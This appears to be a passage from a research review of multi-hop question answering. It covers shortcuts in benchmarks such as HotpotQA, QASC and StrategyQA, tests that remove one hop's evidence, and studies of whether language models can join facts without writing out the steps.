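The WebDetective scores are for models that are now more than a year old. The 2026 slides still list 56.0% as the best result and include no newer models. BrowseComp scores have risen quickly since then. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.2%, with GPT-6 Astra in second place. OpenRouter separately measured Claude Opus 5 at 89.0% in August 2026.

Current agents would probably do much better on WebDetective too, but BrowseComp scores can't show how much better. BrowseComp's questions give clues about the answer, and *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) notes a growing risk that the benchmark's questions and answers have leaked to the models.

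*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) measures how much the scores depend on what models already know. Its 335 BrowseComp-style questions each depend on a little-known fact from the 90 days before the set was built. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, GPT-5.4 scored 43.2%, compared with 72.1% on BrowseComp. People solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried, so the new set is not simply harder. GPT-5.4 still did better than those people, who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up.

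On a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, more than half of the agents' searches started from ideas that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in the documents it had found. *LiveBrowseComp* treats this as a weakness, since an agent can end up searching only to confirm a guess. With an implicit question, however, some ideas have to come from the model. Nothing in "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" suggests looking for a brother's stepmother, so an agent that relies on the text for every step may never try this chain.

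## Does a correct answer show that the facts were composed?

A correct answer is weak evidence of composition, because a system can often reach it without joining the facts. Researchers call such a route a shortcut. A system can take one in at least four ways:

- It can match the question's words to a single sentence. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, discuss a HotpotQA question about what the IFFHS, a football statistics body, voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. Looking for "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992" leads straight to "World's Best Goalkeeper", whoever the father is.
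- It can recall the answer. A language model may have learned in training that uneven heating of air can generate electricity, in which case it needs neither fact about wind.
- It can guess from the type of answer. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, give a question about the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects. Only one of the paragraphs supplied with the question is about an animal.
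- It can eliminate choices. One of QASC's options for what forms caverns is "Something with a head, thorax, and abdomen".

### Shortcuts in HotpotQA

In HotpotQA's standard test, a system receives ten paragraphs with each question. Two contain the needed facts, and the other eight are irrelevant but share words with the question. Jiang and Bansal examined 50 bridge questions by hand and found a word-matching shortcut in 26 of them.

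They added fake paragraphs to test whether systems used these shortcuts. They copied the paragraph containing the answer, changed the answer to a similar one, and replaced the title with that of an unrelated article. In the fake paragraph for the Schmeichel question, the IFFHS voted someone else "World's Best Defender" in 1992. The right answer stays the same because this other person is not Schmeichel's father, but two paragraphs now match the question's words.

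A strong system of the time gave exactly the right answer to 42.3% of the original questions, but only 26.7% when fake paragraphs were added. In 96.3% of the cases where the fake paragraphs turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer included text from a fake paragraph. A version also trained to pick out the needed sentences fell less, from 43.1% to 34.0%.

Min and colleagues built a system that processed each paragraph separately, so it could not combine information across them. It took its answer from the paragraph that seemed most likely to contain one. Its F1 score was 67.1 out of 100, close to the 69.8 of the best system on the public leaderboard. It still scored 52.1 when given only five words of each question, starting from the question word.

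People can take shortcuts too. Graduate students scored 87.4 on 200 bridge questions when given all ten paragraphs. A different group scored 82.1 on the same questions with one of the two needed paragraphs missing.

Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by what a reader needs to answer them.

| What the reader needs | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Both hops | 27% |
| One hop, because the irrelevant paragraphs offer no other plausible answer | 35% |
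| One hop, because part of the question is enough | 26% |
| One hop, because a single fact answers the whole question | 8% |
| Unclear, because the recorded answer is wrong or ambiguous | 4% |

The third row includes a question about who founded Kaiser Ventures. The question describes the founder as an industrialist and the father of modern American shipbuilding, but this description is unnecessary because the company had only one founder.

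The second row includes the original version of the lead-actress question, which asks what government post the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* later held. Jiang and Bansal cite it as hard to answer by word matching, because "What government position" gives a system little to match. But only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government position, so a reader can use a different shortcut and answer without knowing who was in the film.

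Adding more irrelevant paragraphs only partly prevents a system from answering without combining facts. The single-paragraph system still scored 53.1 when it had to find its answer among about 500 paragraphs, including the two needed ones. It had more trouble with questions comparing two things, and did little better than chance on those that clearly required both paragraphs.

Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, looked for shortcuts by asking about each hop separately. They split each of 1,000 bridge questions into two sub-questions, checked these by hand, and gave three leading systems both the sub-questions and the original questions. One original question is about the year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a movie starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. The system correctly answered 1999 but named the movie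 as *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*.

Each system failed at least one part of 50% to 60% of the questions it answered correctly. Some of these failures were only differences in form, such as leaving "(film)" off a title. With more lenient marking, the range was 38% to 49%.

Not all of these failures indicate a shortcut. The clearest sign of one is that the system gets the first part wrong and the second part right, which happened in 22% to 25% of correctly answered questions under lenient marking. A failure on the second part is harder to explain by a shortcut, because that part names the bridge and has the same answer as the whole question. Short questions may have been unfamiliar to the system.

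### Does implicit wording remove the shortcuts?

Implicit wording makes word matching harder because the question shares fewer words with the facts. Geva and colleagues also expected StrategyQA's short questions to offer fewer clues. But a system can still answer correctly without composing the facts, by recalling the answer, guessing or eliminating choices.

Given only StrategyQA's questions and no supporting text, RoBERTa scored 63.6%, against 53.9% for always giving the more common answer, a difference of about 48 questions. The model may have remembered the facts and combined them, or it may have relied on a loose association. For "Would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?", the recorded steps are to find where penguins live, what makes that habitat suitable, and whether Miami has those conditions. But a model could also answer "no" just because "penguin" and "Miami" seldom occur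 together.

Patterns specific to StrategyQA's questions probably explain little of the score. A RoBERTa model that had not been trained on other question sets scored only 53.6%, even with search results. The training and test questions were also written by different people, so a model could not benefit from learning one writer's habits. The higher score seems to have come from training on the other question sets, which could have improved the model's reasoning or its guesses.

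QASC's questions are multiple-choice, so a model can answer them by eliminating wrong options. Workers originally wrote three wrong options for each question, and a BERT model could often reject them. For "What can trigger immune response?", the wrong options were desire, pain and death. Khot and colleagues therefore expanded each question to eight options. They drew candidates from the correct answers to other questions, so that the right answer would not stand out, and ranked each candidate by whether both, one or neither of two BERT models preferred it to the right answer. The table shows the accuracy of a similar BERT model on the development questions.

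| Answer options | With one search | With two searches |
|---|---|---|
| Four, with workers' wrong options | 78.2% | 86.4% |
| Eight, with random additions | 74.9% | 83.3% |
| Eight, with additions chosen to fool models | 61.7% | 72.9% |

With two searches, adding random options lowered accuracy by about 3 points, and choosing options to fool models lowered it by another 10. Some of the original 86.4% therefore depended on weak options. The drop might be smaller for a different kind of model, because Khot and colleagues chose the options using BERT and then tested BERT on them. They also added and removed some questions, so the first row is not exactly comparable with the others.

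Even in the harder version, a reader can eliminate some options. The cavern question's eight options include the insect description, "basic building blocks of life" and "At the peak of a mountain". A reader who rejects those and knows that magma is not found in groundwater can narrow the choice to four without thinking about carbonic acid.

The options alone are of little help to a simple program. One that picked the option least like the others scored 18.0%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Newer language models may get more from them. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that models beat chance on two other multiple-choice sets, ARC and MMLU, when given only the options.

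Some QASC questions also don't need two facts. Of the 50 that Khot and colleagues examined, 7 needed only one fact and 4 used neither of the recorded facts. The remaining 78% can't be compared with the 27% of HotpotQA bridge questions that needed both hops, because the two studies used different criteria. Min and colleagues counted a question as single-hop if weak alternatives gave the answer away. Khot and colleagues looked at which facts each question used, but not at whether a reader could eliminate the other options.

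### Right answers and valid explanations

QASC scores rose quickly after its release. *UnifiedQA* (2020) reports 89.6% for a model with 11 billion parameters that read the results of the two-step search, and 78.5% for the same kind of model without them. Models have improved greatly since 2020, so these figures don't describe current models.

*Best of Both Worlds* (Storks, Gao and colleagues, 2022) contrasts the 90% accuracy with the fact that only 76% of questions have a valid pair of supporting sentences in eQASC, the collection of such pairs that Jhamtani and Clark built for QASC. The paper concludes that explaining QASC's answers is harder than finding them.

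The 90% is how often a model chose the right option, while the 76% is how often a keyword search, given the right answer, found at least one valid pair of facts among its top ten. The 76% doesn't describe any model's reasoning. It also doesn't mean that the other 24% of questions lack an explanation, because each question came with a pair of facts from the start.

A better search would raise the 76%. When Storks and colleagues widened the search and kept 200 pairs per question, it found the originally recorded pair for 46.5% of questions, up from 31.1%. Jhamtani and Clark also tested a model that picks the best pair from the search results. Its first choice was valid for 54% of questions, and for 82% once they added the recorded pair to the candidates.

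The comparison still suggests that some correct answers didn't come from joining the retrieved facts. UnifiedQA's model received the results of essentially the same search. Even if it correctly answered every question for which that search had found a valid pair, it must also have correctly answered about 14% of all questions without one. It could have used memory, a single fact or elimination. It might also have combined facts from different pairs, which the annotators did not consider.

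A valid pair also would not show that the system composed the two facts to reach its answer. Storks and colleagues distinguish explaining how a system reached a decision from gathering evidence that supports it, and the pairs in eQASC only provide supporting evidence. A system can choose an answer by eliminating the other seven options and then find two sentences that justify it.

### Removing one fact at a time

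More convincing evidence comes from changing what the system reads. If its answer depends on joining two facts, removing or altering either one should change the answer, while removing unrelated text should not. WebDetective used a test of this kind to select its questions, and *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, September 2026) used one to check existing datasets.

A model answered the question with all its text, then answered it again with the evidence for one hop removed, and so on for every hop. As a control, the model also answered with a similar amount of irrelevant text removed.

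Their main measure, the Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR), covers only the questions that the model answered correctly with the full text:

$$\text{BNR} = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{i \in I} \frac{1}{|H_i|} \sum_{h \in H_i} (1 - D_{ih})$$

Here $I$ is the set of those questions, $H_i$ is the set of hops in question $i$, and $D_{ih}$ is 1 if the model still answers correctly without the evidence for hop $h$ and 0 if it doesn't. A two-hop question contributes 1 if each removal on its own makes the answer wrong, 1/2 if only one does, and 0 if neither does.

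The table gives averages for DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. The last row is for a version of HotpotQA with added paragraphs that form complete but false chains.

| Dataset | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, one hop's evidence removed | Accuracy, irrelevant text removed | BNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 87.4% | 65.4% | 87.3% | 27.4% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 88.6% | 74.5% | 89.1% | 17.0% |
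| HotpotQA | 81.2% | 69.7% | 81.5% | 16.6% |
| HotpotQA with false chains | 87.8% | 44.8% | 86.4% | 48.9% |

Word matching alone can't explain a score as low as HotpotQA's 16.6%. A model that skipped the first hop and read the answer from the second paragraph would score 50%, because removing the second fact would still spoil its answer. At 16.6%, the models must still have given the answer at least two thirds of the time without the evidence for the second hop. They probably remembered many of the answers. They may also have found some in the remaining text, since Tao and colleagues removed only the marked sentences, not the whole paragraph.

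MuSiQue did only slightly better, even though its filter removed pairs of questions that a model could answer without connecting them. The filter used models from 2021 or earlier, which had memorized far less than current ones.

### Rebuilding the questions

Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions to make every hop necessary. They made three changes:

1. They replaced the names in the question, the needed facts and the answer with invented ones, so that a model could not recall the answer.
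2. They split some facts into pieces that a reader has to combine. For example, one sentence lists a manuscript under entry E7 of a catalogue, and another gives the museum for entry E7.
3. They added complete competing paths that lead to other answers.

In one example, the reader must find the museum displaying a manuscript by Evan Hale's son. The son wrote *Winter Letters*, which is at Harbor Museum. A competing path leads from Hale's nephew to *Cedar Pages*, which is at West Museum. Because looking for any manuscript in a museum now gives two answers, the reader has to use the family relation to choose between them.

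The average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. Accuracy with the full text fell from 86.1–88.7% to 68.5–83.5%. Models' wrong answers exactly matched the end of a competing path 64% to 70% of the time. Tao and colleagues did not use the removal results to choose which questions to keep, so selection can't explain the increase in BNR.

They also tested the changes separately on 73 questions.

| Version | Accuracy, full text | BNR |
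|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 94.9% | 23.3% |
| Invented names and rewritten facts | 93.0% | 57.9% |
| The same, with competing paths | 82.8% | 91.3% |

These questions have two to four hops, and a model that relied only on the last fact would have a BNR of about 41%. On the original questions the models' BNR is below that, which again suggests that they answered from memory. Inventing names and rewriting the facts raised the BNR above 41% with almost no loss of accuracy, so the models could use the earlier facts when they had to. The competing paths made them use those facts much more consistently.

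A high BNR means little without reasonable accuracy. Suppose a model ignores the facts and picks at random among four museums. It is right a quarter of the time, and after a removal it is wrong three quarters of the time, which gives a BNR of 75%. In general, a model that guesses with accuracy $a$ has a BNR of $1 - a$. By this formula, the models' accuracy on the rebuilt MuSiQue questions would give a BNR of at most about 32%, so guessing can't account for a BNR of 94%.

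Tao and colleagues note that the measure shows whether a model still gives the answer after a hop is removed, not whether the model used that hop internally. They removed whole paragraphs from the MuSiQue questions, so the results don't show whether a model needed each piece of a split fact.

### Applying the test to implicit questions

Tao and colleagues did not test QASC or StrategyQA, and their method would need changes for both. The path through Hale's nephew is clearly wrong because the question specifies a son. An implicit question doesn't specify its intermediate relations, so an added path might be another valid way to reach an answer.

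Removing a fact is also less informative when several combinations of facts lead to the same answer, as they often do in QASC. If a model still answers the wind question without the recorded sentence about wind, it may have combined two other facts. A fair test would have to remove enough facts to break every valid combination.

Removing a needed fact is also a weak test for yes/no questions, because the model can still guess correctly half the time. Changing the fact works better. Suppose the question is "Did Evan Hale use a laptop?" and Hale is an invented man who, according to the text, died in 1851. The answer is "no". If the year becomes 2015, the dates no longer rule out a laptop, and a model that relied on them should stop answering "no". Because Hale is invented, the model can't remember the answer, but it still has to work out that the dates matter.

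## Can a model join facts without writing the steps down?

Language models can join two facts without writing anything before the answer, and the strongest models of 2026 can sometimes join four or more. They are less reliable at this than when they write the steps down, and small models often fail even when they can recall each fact separately. Nearly all the evidence comes from explicit questions, so it shows whether a model can carry out a decomposition but not whether it can find one.

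Latent composition is the ability to join facts without writing the steps down. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model first has to identify the singer internally as Stevie Wonder. It then has to use this intermediate answer, called the bridge entity, to recall his mother's name, Lula.

### Both facts known, joint question missed

A wrong answer to a two-hop question may only mean that the model lacks one of the facts. Ofir Press and colleagues therefore introduced the compositionality gap, which covers only questions whose separate facts the model knows:

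$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{questions with every single fact right but the joint answer wrong}}{\text{questions with every single fact right}}$$

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorted two models' answers in a way that allows this calculation. The table shows the gap for questions with two to four hops.

| Model | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 298 of 531 (56%) | 366 of 499 (73%) | 178 of 220 (81%) |
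| Llama 3 8B | 420 of 1,029 (41%) | 477 of 807 (59%) | 397 of 672 (59%) |

The gap probably understates how often these models fail to compose, because some of the right answers may come from memory or another shortcut.

### Looking for the bridge inside the model

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a list of numbers, called its internal state, which every layer updates. After the last layer, the model converts a token's state into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the state at an earlier layer, to show which tokens are already likely at that point.

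Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used the logit lens on 45,595 two-hop prompts and three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 model. They scored how strongly layer $l$ recalls the bridge $b$ as

$$\text{recall}_l(b) = \log P_l(\text{first token of } b)$$

where $P_l$ is the probability from the logit lens at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge, here "the singer of 'Superstition'".

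To test the first hop, they compared this score with the score for a phrase about someone else, such as "the singer of 'Thriller'". If the model ignored the song title, the right phrase would produce the higher score for Stevie Wonder about half the time. In the best layer, the right phrase produced the higher score 71% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter model and 78% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

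To test the second hop, they nudged the model's internal state in the direction that strengthens recall of the bridge, then checked whether its predictions became more like those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened in 64% of cases for the smallest model and 61% for the largest, again compared with 50% by chance. The larger model was no better at using the bridge, although it was better at identifying it.

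Both tests succeeded for up to 46% of prompts in the smallest model, compared with 25% by chance. But two unrelated tests with success rates of 71% and 64% would both succeed about 45% of the time. The combined figure therefore adds little evidence that the two hops work together.

The averages also hide large differences between question types. In the largest model, 12 of the 52 types had a combined rate above 64%. All three models did well on one type, which asks for the national anthem of a country identified by its president. Yang and colleagues point out that they followed only one possible route through the model, so they may have missed composition elsewhere.

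These tests measure changes inside the model, not whether its answers are right. Members of the same group later tested answers, excluding questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training text. When the best models knew both facts, they joined them about 80% of the time if the bridge was a country, but only about 5% of the time if it was a year.

### A bridge that arrives too late

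One explanation for the weak second hop is that the model finds the bridge too late. Information moves through the layers in one direction, and models seem to store each fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers. Suppose the 20th layer holds the fact that John Lennon performed "Imagine", while the 10th holds the fact that Yoko Ono was his wife. By the time the model identifies Lennon, the computation has already passed the layer that could supply his wife's name.

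Writing the steps down avoids this problem. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the name goes back in as input and passes through every layer again. Liu and colleagues describe earlier experiments that had a similar effect without writing. In these experiments, copying an internal state from a later layer into an earlier one improved the answers to multi-hop questions.

The order of the layers can't be the whole explanation, however. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, calculate that if facts were spread evenly across the layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order. Accuracy should then be around 50%, but in their main experiment it was no better than chance. The model still could not join the facts when they forced the right order by training only its lower layers on the first facts and only higher layers on the second.

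Models may not always find the bridge first, either. On two-hop questions, Liu and colleagues could read the bridge from Llama 3 8B at about layer 5 and the answer at about layer 10. On four-hop questions, they could read the final answer at about layer 4, before the first bridge, which appeared between layers 5 and 6. They suggest that the early answer works like an intuition that later layers can confirm or replace.

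Those figures average over questions the model answered correctly and compare different positions in the question. They are good evidence against a strict hop-by-hop order, but they don't show that the model skips the bridge entity.

### Facts that no one has joined before

To rule out memorized answers, Balesni and colleagues taught models facts about invented people. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. The test question is where Russ's spouse was born.

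The experiment used 693 chains of two linked facts. For 450 of them, training included both separate facts and the joint question, so the model could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, training included only the separate facts, and the joint questions served as the test. The models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o.

All four models learned the separate facts and could usually join them when they wrote out the steps. Without those steps, their accuracy on the test questions was no better than chance. The researchers could also measure probabilities in the two open models, which assigned the right answer about the same probability as answers taken at random from other questions.

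Llama 3 8B did better when it had seen the two facts together, answering some joint questions correctly if both facts were in the same training document or both were in the prompt. However, training on a document with both facts may have linked Russ directly to Showing, without going through Hay.

The clearest success came from combining one invented fact with one real one. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked it who created that person's favourite language. The model had to recall Scala's creator from its original training. No document could have linked the fictional person to Scala's creator, so a stored answer can't explain the model's success.

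Over 17 sets of invented facts, the model answered about 20% of these questions correctly. It recalled more than 99% of the first facts and about 65% of the second, so it would have scored roughly 64% if it had always joined the facts it recalled. It therefore joined them in a little under a third of the cases where it could have, which shows that a model can join facts without writing the steps down.

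A model can fail to join facts even when they are all in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave newly trained models three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, then asked about a birth year. Even models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat the one-third accuracy expected from guessing among the three years. The largest models showed some early ability, but adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage.

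### What training has to include

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation for why an invented fact would combine with a real one but not with another invented one. They trained a small eight-layer model on invented facts. The model saw every fact separately, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-hop training questions. They then tested it on new pairs of facts.

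| First fact appeared in two-hop training | Second fact appeared in two-hop training | Accuracy on new two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Reached 100% |
| No | Yes | Improved late in training |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

Whether the model could answer a two-hop question depended only on how the second fact had been used in training. When the model answers a single-fact question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers convert it into output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge and the upper layers have to look up the second fact, which they learn to do only for facts that have served as a second hop.

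Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the upper layers extra training on the missing facts. They supplied each fact as a pair of internal states, the form in which a bridge would reach those layers, and showed the model no new two-hop questions. Accuracy on the failing combinations rose substantially.

This could explain the result with Scala. Ordinary text often refers to well-known things indirectly, so the model may have learned to recall facts about Scala from a description. The invented spouses in the test chains had never served as a bridge. In the experiment with programming languages, only the first fact was invented. A good check would be to pair a real first fact with an invented second one. If this explanation is right, the model should fail to combine them.

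Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a similar limit in ordinary English. They trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The training text gave only separate facts for one group, but for the other it also combined facts, for example by giving the birthday of someone's friend without naming the friend.

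For the second group, a model could answer 97% of single-fact questions but only about 1% of two-hop questions. None of the nine kinds of added text changed this. For the first group, two-hop accuracy reached 76% with the best mixture. When the only added text always named the friend, accuracy stayed at 2%. The model seems to need practice on text that leaves out the bridge, as the test questions do.

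The 76% may partly reflect stored answers, since the training text had already combined facts about those people. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general way to compose facts. Their models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger models trained on varied text.

With enough examples, small models can learn longer chains. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* trained models from scratch on 500 invented people and 20 relations. About 20,000 training questions were enough for two hops. Three hops took ten times as many, and four hops took a hundred times as many, or 2 million. With 1 million, accuracy on four-hop questions was 6.3%.

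The test questions were new, but they came from the same pool as the training questions, so almost every fact would have appeared in some other multi-hop question. This is the same condition under which Zhang and colleagues' model succeeded.

Longer questions required more training examples mostly because they had more possible combinations of relations. With 20 relations, there are 400 combinations for two hops and 160,000 for four. When the researchers always used the same relations for the first two hops, the model still had to join four facts but had far fewer combinations to learn, and it learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 examples.

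### Using the same layers twice

If the upper layers lack facts stored in the lower layers, one remedy is to run the same layers twice. The first pass finds the bridge, and the second can use the same stored facts to find the answer. Zhang and colleagues built a model of this kind, called a looped transformer, and it succeeded on all four combinations in the table above.

Looping alone doesn't always enable a model to join facts. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested an ordinary model, a simple looped model and a more elaborate looped model on questions whose bridge had never been a bridge in training. Each model answered at most 1.2% of them. The training set had only two two-hop examples for each individual fact used in them, and Zhang and Chen note that looped models can succeed with many more.

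The paper's own design, Baton, converts the result of the first pass back into the form of an input word, so the second pass receives the bridge much as it would if the model had written it down. Two of the three versions answered almost every question when training rewarded only the final answer.

However, language models normally learn to predict every token, and training them this way made the ability less stable. The best version's accuracy rose to an average peak of 78% and then fell. During the decline, the model still recalled both facts but stopped using the bridge correctly in the second hop.

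### What newer models can do

Large models improved considerably during this period. The table shows the percentage of questions they answered correctly without written steps in a January 2026 test. A typical question was "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Always giving the most common answer would have been correct less than 5% of the time.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
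|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model in the test was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Gemini 3 Pro's scores are somewhat uncertain because its reasoning can't be switched off. The test marked an answer wrong if any reasoning came back with it, but some reasoning might have stayed hidden.

Filler tokens also helped Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. These were the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. They contain no information about the answer, but they give the model more positions at which to compute. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions, and Claude Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%.

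In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) applied the logit lens to those filler positions in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In one task, the model has to recall two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and add them. When it answered correctly, the first number appeared early in the filler, the second appeared later, and the sum appeared just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

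When a question asks for the sum of two facts, neither lookup depends on the other, unlike in a chain. The question about Aristotle and the laptop also needs two independent lookups, one for each date, followed by a comparison. Gemini 3 Pro answered 89% of addition questions correctly, compared with 60% of two-hop questions, although the two sets also differ in other ways. Implicit questions that end in a comparison may therefore be easier to answer without written steps than chains like the one through wind.

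GPT-6 Astra, a later model, can follow longer chains. In an informal test of 24 prompts, it never did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol and often did much better. In four of the prompts, the model has to name the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor has an airport named after him, and each row of the table adds a step to finding that airport.

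| How the question identifies the airport | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| It serves Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| It serves the last capital city down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the river identified as the longest through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm identified as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from asking one question 20 or 50 times, so it is weak evidence about other questions of the same length. The questions were newly written, so memorized answers are unlikely. GPT-6 Astra appears to use a looped design, which would fit the experiments with small models, but OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model's greater general ability, and this test can't determine the cause.

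### The question already names the relations

The Tesla question is hard to answer without writing down the steps, but its wording specifies which facts to look up. The model has to find the age at which Tesla died and then the element with that atomic number. The questions about Stevie Wonder's mother, Russ's spouse and the airport work the same way. They all test whether a model can combine facts when the question already gives the decomposition.

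In the wind question, the model must choose which relations to use. In the experiment with 20 relations, models needed many examples to learn to carry out the different combinations, even though each question specified which one to use. To answer an implicit question, a model would also have to learn which combination to use.

A model's success rate on explicit questions can't predict its rate on implicit ones. The model might join facts well but choose the wrong relations. It might also do better than expected because it has memorized the answer to a familiar question.

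Few tests of implicit questions rule out written steps, and those that do were not designed to separate the possible reasons for a right or wrong answer. When models answer StrategyQA's questions directly, correct guesses and memorized answers count as successes. The Chinese commonsense benchmark comes closer to measuring a compositionality gap because it also tested the sub-questions. However, it can't distinguish a failure to choose the steps from a failure to combine them.

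The methods for finding a bridge inside a model also depend on explicit wording. Yang and colleagues measured recall at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge. "Differential heating of air can be harnessed for what?" has no phrase that describes wind, so there is no obvious place to measure recall. Brauer and colleagues' method might adapt better, because it collects likely words from many positions and layers and doesn't require knowing where the intermediate result should be. A researcher could add filler after the wind question and check whether "wind" appears among those words.

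A controlled test could combine this with the design that Balesni and colleagues used for Scala. Researchers could teach a model that an invented process produces wind, but not supply the real fact that wind is used for producing electricity. They could then ask for a direct answer to two versions of a multiple-choice question. The explicit version would ask what something produced by the process can be used for, and the implicit version would ask what the process can be harnessed for. Both require the same two facts, and the model could not have memorized either answer. If the model often answered the explicit version correctly but missed the implicit one, the difference would measure how much accuracy it loses when it has to find the relations itself.
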